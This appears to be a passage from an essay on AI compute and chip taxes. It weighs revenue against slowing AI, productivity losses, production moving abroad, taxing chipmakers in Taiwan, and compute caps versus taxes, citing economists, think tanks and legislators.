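A tax usually can't both slow AI a lot and raise a lot of money. Gordon and Patel argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, a Tax Policy Center article, that a tax large enough to reduce AI use sharply also shrinks the activity it taxes. A tax that raises a lot of money probably leaves AI growing much as before. They think a tax on windfall profits would not discourage AI at all, but that governments would struggle to identify those profits and might wait years for the money.

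The conflict between raising revenue and delaying AI is clearest when chips are scarce. While fabs are sold out, a chip tax could raise tens of billions of dollars from sellers' profits without delaying AI. Once output can adjust, the conflict is milder than Gordon and Patel suggest. In the table above, higher rates bring both more delay and more revenue because buyers keep their total spending the same. The two goals would conflict if buyers cut their budgets or moved abroad.

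Even a very high tax would not raise enough to replace the income tax. If the world spent $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres, and a 100% tax covered all of it, governments would together collect about $500 billion, less than a fifth of what American income taxes raise. According to Albrecht, Korinek has said that a compute tax would raise only "a little bit of money". That understates the revenue from a 100% tax but is fair for the rates in the current bills.

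Slowing AI could also reduce government revenue from other sources. Gordon and Patel cite a study in which AI reduces projected American federal debt by 39 to 49 percentage points of GDP over three decades, because a larger economy produces more tax revenue. A government that relied on AI revenue might also be reluctant to let AI slow down. The law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz say their proposal for public ownership of AI companies would likewise give the Treasury an interest in keeping share prices high.

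### Lost productivity

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) argues that a compute tax would make the whole economy less productive. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* cites official forecasts that American productivity will grow 1.4% a year until 2035, compared with over 3% in many years of the 1960s. ITIF expects AI to help close the gap, and argues that a tax would discourage small firms from adopting AI and raise costs in drug development, weather forecasting and fraud detection. It also expects AI to cause little unemployment, because it estimates that at most 8% of jobs are at high risk of automation. In *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (ITIF, 2026), it accepts that governments may need to rethink taxes on profits or consumption.

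Albrecht makes this objection from economic theory. In a well-known result, Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees concluded that governments should tax finished products rather than the inputs used to make them. Taxing an input makes businesses produce less efficiently, leaving less to share. Computing is an input to a growing number of products, so the cost of taxing it would spread widely.

These arguments are strong against a compute tax meant only to raise money but weaker against one meant to slow AI, because the result about inputs assumes that the input does no harm to outsiders. If an input does cause harm, economists since Arthur Pigou in 1920 have recommended a tax equal to that harm. Albrecht accepts that a compute tax makes sense for people who want less AI. He adds that computing may also benefit outsiders, since people learn from each other's work, and that nobody can measure the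 harm or the benefit well enough to set a rate.

The economic loss from a modest delay would also be limited. If AI added one percentage point a year to growth, a four-month delay would leave the economy about a third of 1% smaller than without the delay. For the United States, that is roughly $100 billion a year, which could be worth paying if people used the extra four months to make a disaster much less likely.

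### Leakage

ITIF's other main objection is that AI companies would move. It says Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates already attract data centres, and predicts that an American tax would barely change the pace of AI worldwide. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, also fears that a tax would push development abroad, and would rather see decisions about AI made in the United States than in China, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). Another Republican, Senator Josh Hawley, called the push to tax AI companies "not bad".

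ITIF is largely right about a tax in one country, especially while chips are scarce. If an American tax halved purchases in the United States, which gets about 72% of new AI computing power, about 36% of the world's new chips would become available to other buyers. If nobody else bought them, AI would eventually be almost three months behind. If foreign buyers bought them all, which is likely when fabs are sold out, AI would hardly slow.

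Faivre and Cen suggest that countries could adopt the same tax together, or tax the use of AI, which is harder to move than a data centre. Coordination would help, but a tax on use would again leave training untaxed. Mowshowitz warns that a single tax haven could sell untaxed AI services to everyone else.

A tax at the factory would avoid much of this problem. A chip taxed in Taiwan would already carry the cost when it reached Brazil or the Gulf, so a data centre could not escape the tax by moving. Chipmakers could avoid it only by moving production, which takes years. The tax would not cover Chinese factories, but they probably supply less than a tenth as much AI computing power as Nvidia. It would still give them a price advantage, which would grow with the tax rate.

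### Who would tax the factories

Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands appears to have proposed such a tax. Taiwan would have some reason to, because while advanced chips are scarce, it could take a share of foreign companies' profits, much as an oil exporter does. A 25% charge on TSMC's sales for high-performance computing would raise about $30 billion a year if sales held steady. Some of that money would come from TSMC, which could otherwise have raised its own prices.

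A tax high enough to slow AI would be against Taiwan's interests. It would encourage TSMC to build more in Arizona and its customers to prepare designs for Samsung or Intel. It would also anger the United States, whose companies buy most of the chips and whose protection Taiwan needs. The Dutch government has even less reason to tax ASML's machines, because the tax would slow only new fabs while existing ones kept running, and the government is already fighting American limits on the company's sales.

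Irwin and colleagues expect the United States and China to resist AI taxes imposed by smaller countries, just as the United States threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services. They suggest that willing countries act together, and cite the European Union, which passed its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition. But the EU has power over AI companies because it has so many of their customers, whereas a chip tax would require the cooperation of the countries that make chips. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan all depend on the United States for their security.

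The tax therefore probably needs American support. If an American government wanted to slow AI, it could offer the chip-producing countries a share of the revenue, which would make a tax easier for them to accept than a limit on output. Without American support, Taiwan might at most levy a modest tax to raise revenue.

### Taxes and caps

A government could instead limit the number of chips or the amount of computing, as MIRI's draft treaty would. A cap would give the government more certainty than a tax about the quantity, but less about the extra cost.

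The effect of a tax on purchases is very uncertain because nobody knows how buyers would respond to much higher prices. If a government sets a 100% tax to halve purchases, but buyers are half as sensitive to price as it assumed, purchases fall by only 29%. If they are twice as sensitive, purchases fall by 75%. A cap would halve purchases in both cases, but the price of computing would quadruple in the first case and rise by 41% in the second.

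The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 when a cap is better than a tax. A cap is safer if harm rises steeply once the quantity passes some level, because a small excess could be disastrous. A tax is better if harm rises slowly but the cost of cutting back rises steeply, because it prevents needlessly expensive cuts.

The online essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* applies similar reasoning to AI. It proposes a hard cap on the computing power companies use for AI research, and a cap on individual training runs, to guard against dangers that might appear suddenly, such as a system that escapes control. Below the research cap, companies would pay a tax that rose with their use, to address harms that grow more smoothly. A separate tax on running powerful models would slow job losses. *Keep the Future Human*, a book-length case against building superintelligence,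 also argues for hard, unambiguous limits, partly so that countries can check that their rivals are complying.

Caps on computing power suit sudden dangers better than taxes do, but someone has to set the limit, and nobody knows how much computing power would be dangerous. That amount also falls as algorithms improve, so a fixed cap becomes steadily weaker, much as a fixed tax does.

For job losses, the greater uncertainty is whether AI harms workers at all. In a paper summarised by TaxProf Blog's *Choi & Connell* (2026), Jonathan Choi and Paul Connell find that any fixed policy does badly if it rests on the wrong view of AI. They propose a sales tax on AI use that rises when AI reduces wages or jobs and becomes a subsidy when wages rise. Casar's bill adjusts in a similar way but never becomes a subsidy. This approach works for harms that show up gradually in wage statistics, but it would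 not help against a catastrophe that came without warning.

A cap also works sooner than a tax while fabs are sold out, because it would reduce the number of chips sold from the day it began, whereas a tax would first reduce sellers' profits. If the government auctioned the permits, it would get a guaranteed reduction and also collect the money that recipients of free permits would gain from the shortage. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a market in AI permits, though to reward efficiency and help universities and small companies compete. Permits for chips would face the same leakage as a tax, so the countries that make the chips would have to issue the permits or agree to enforce them.
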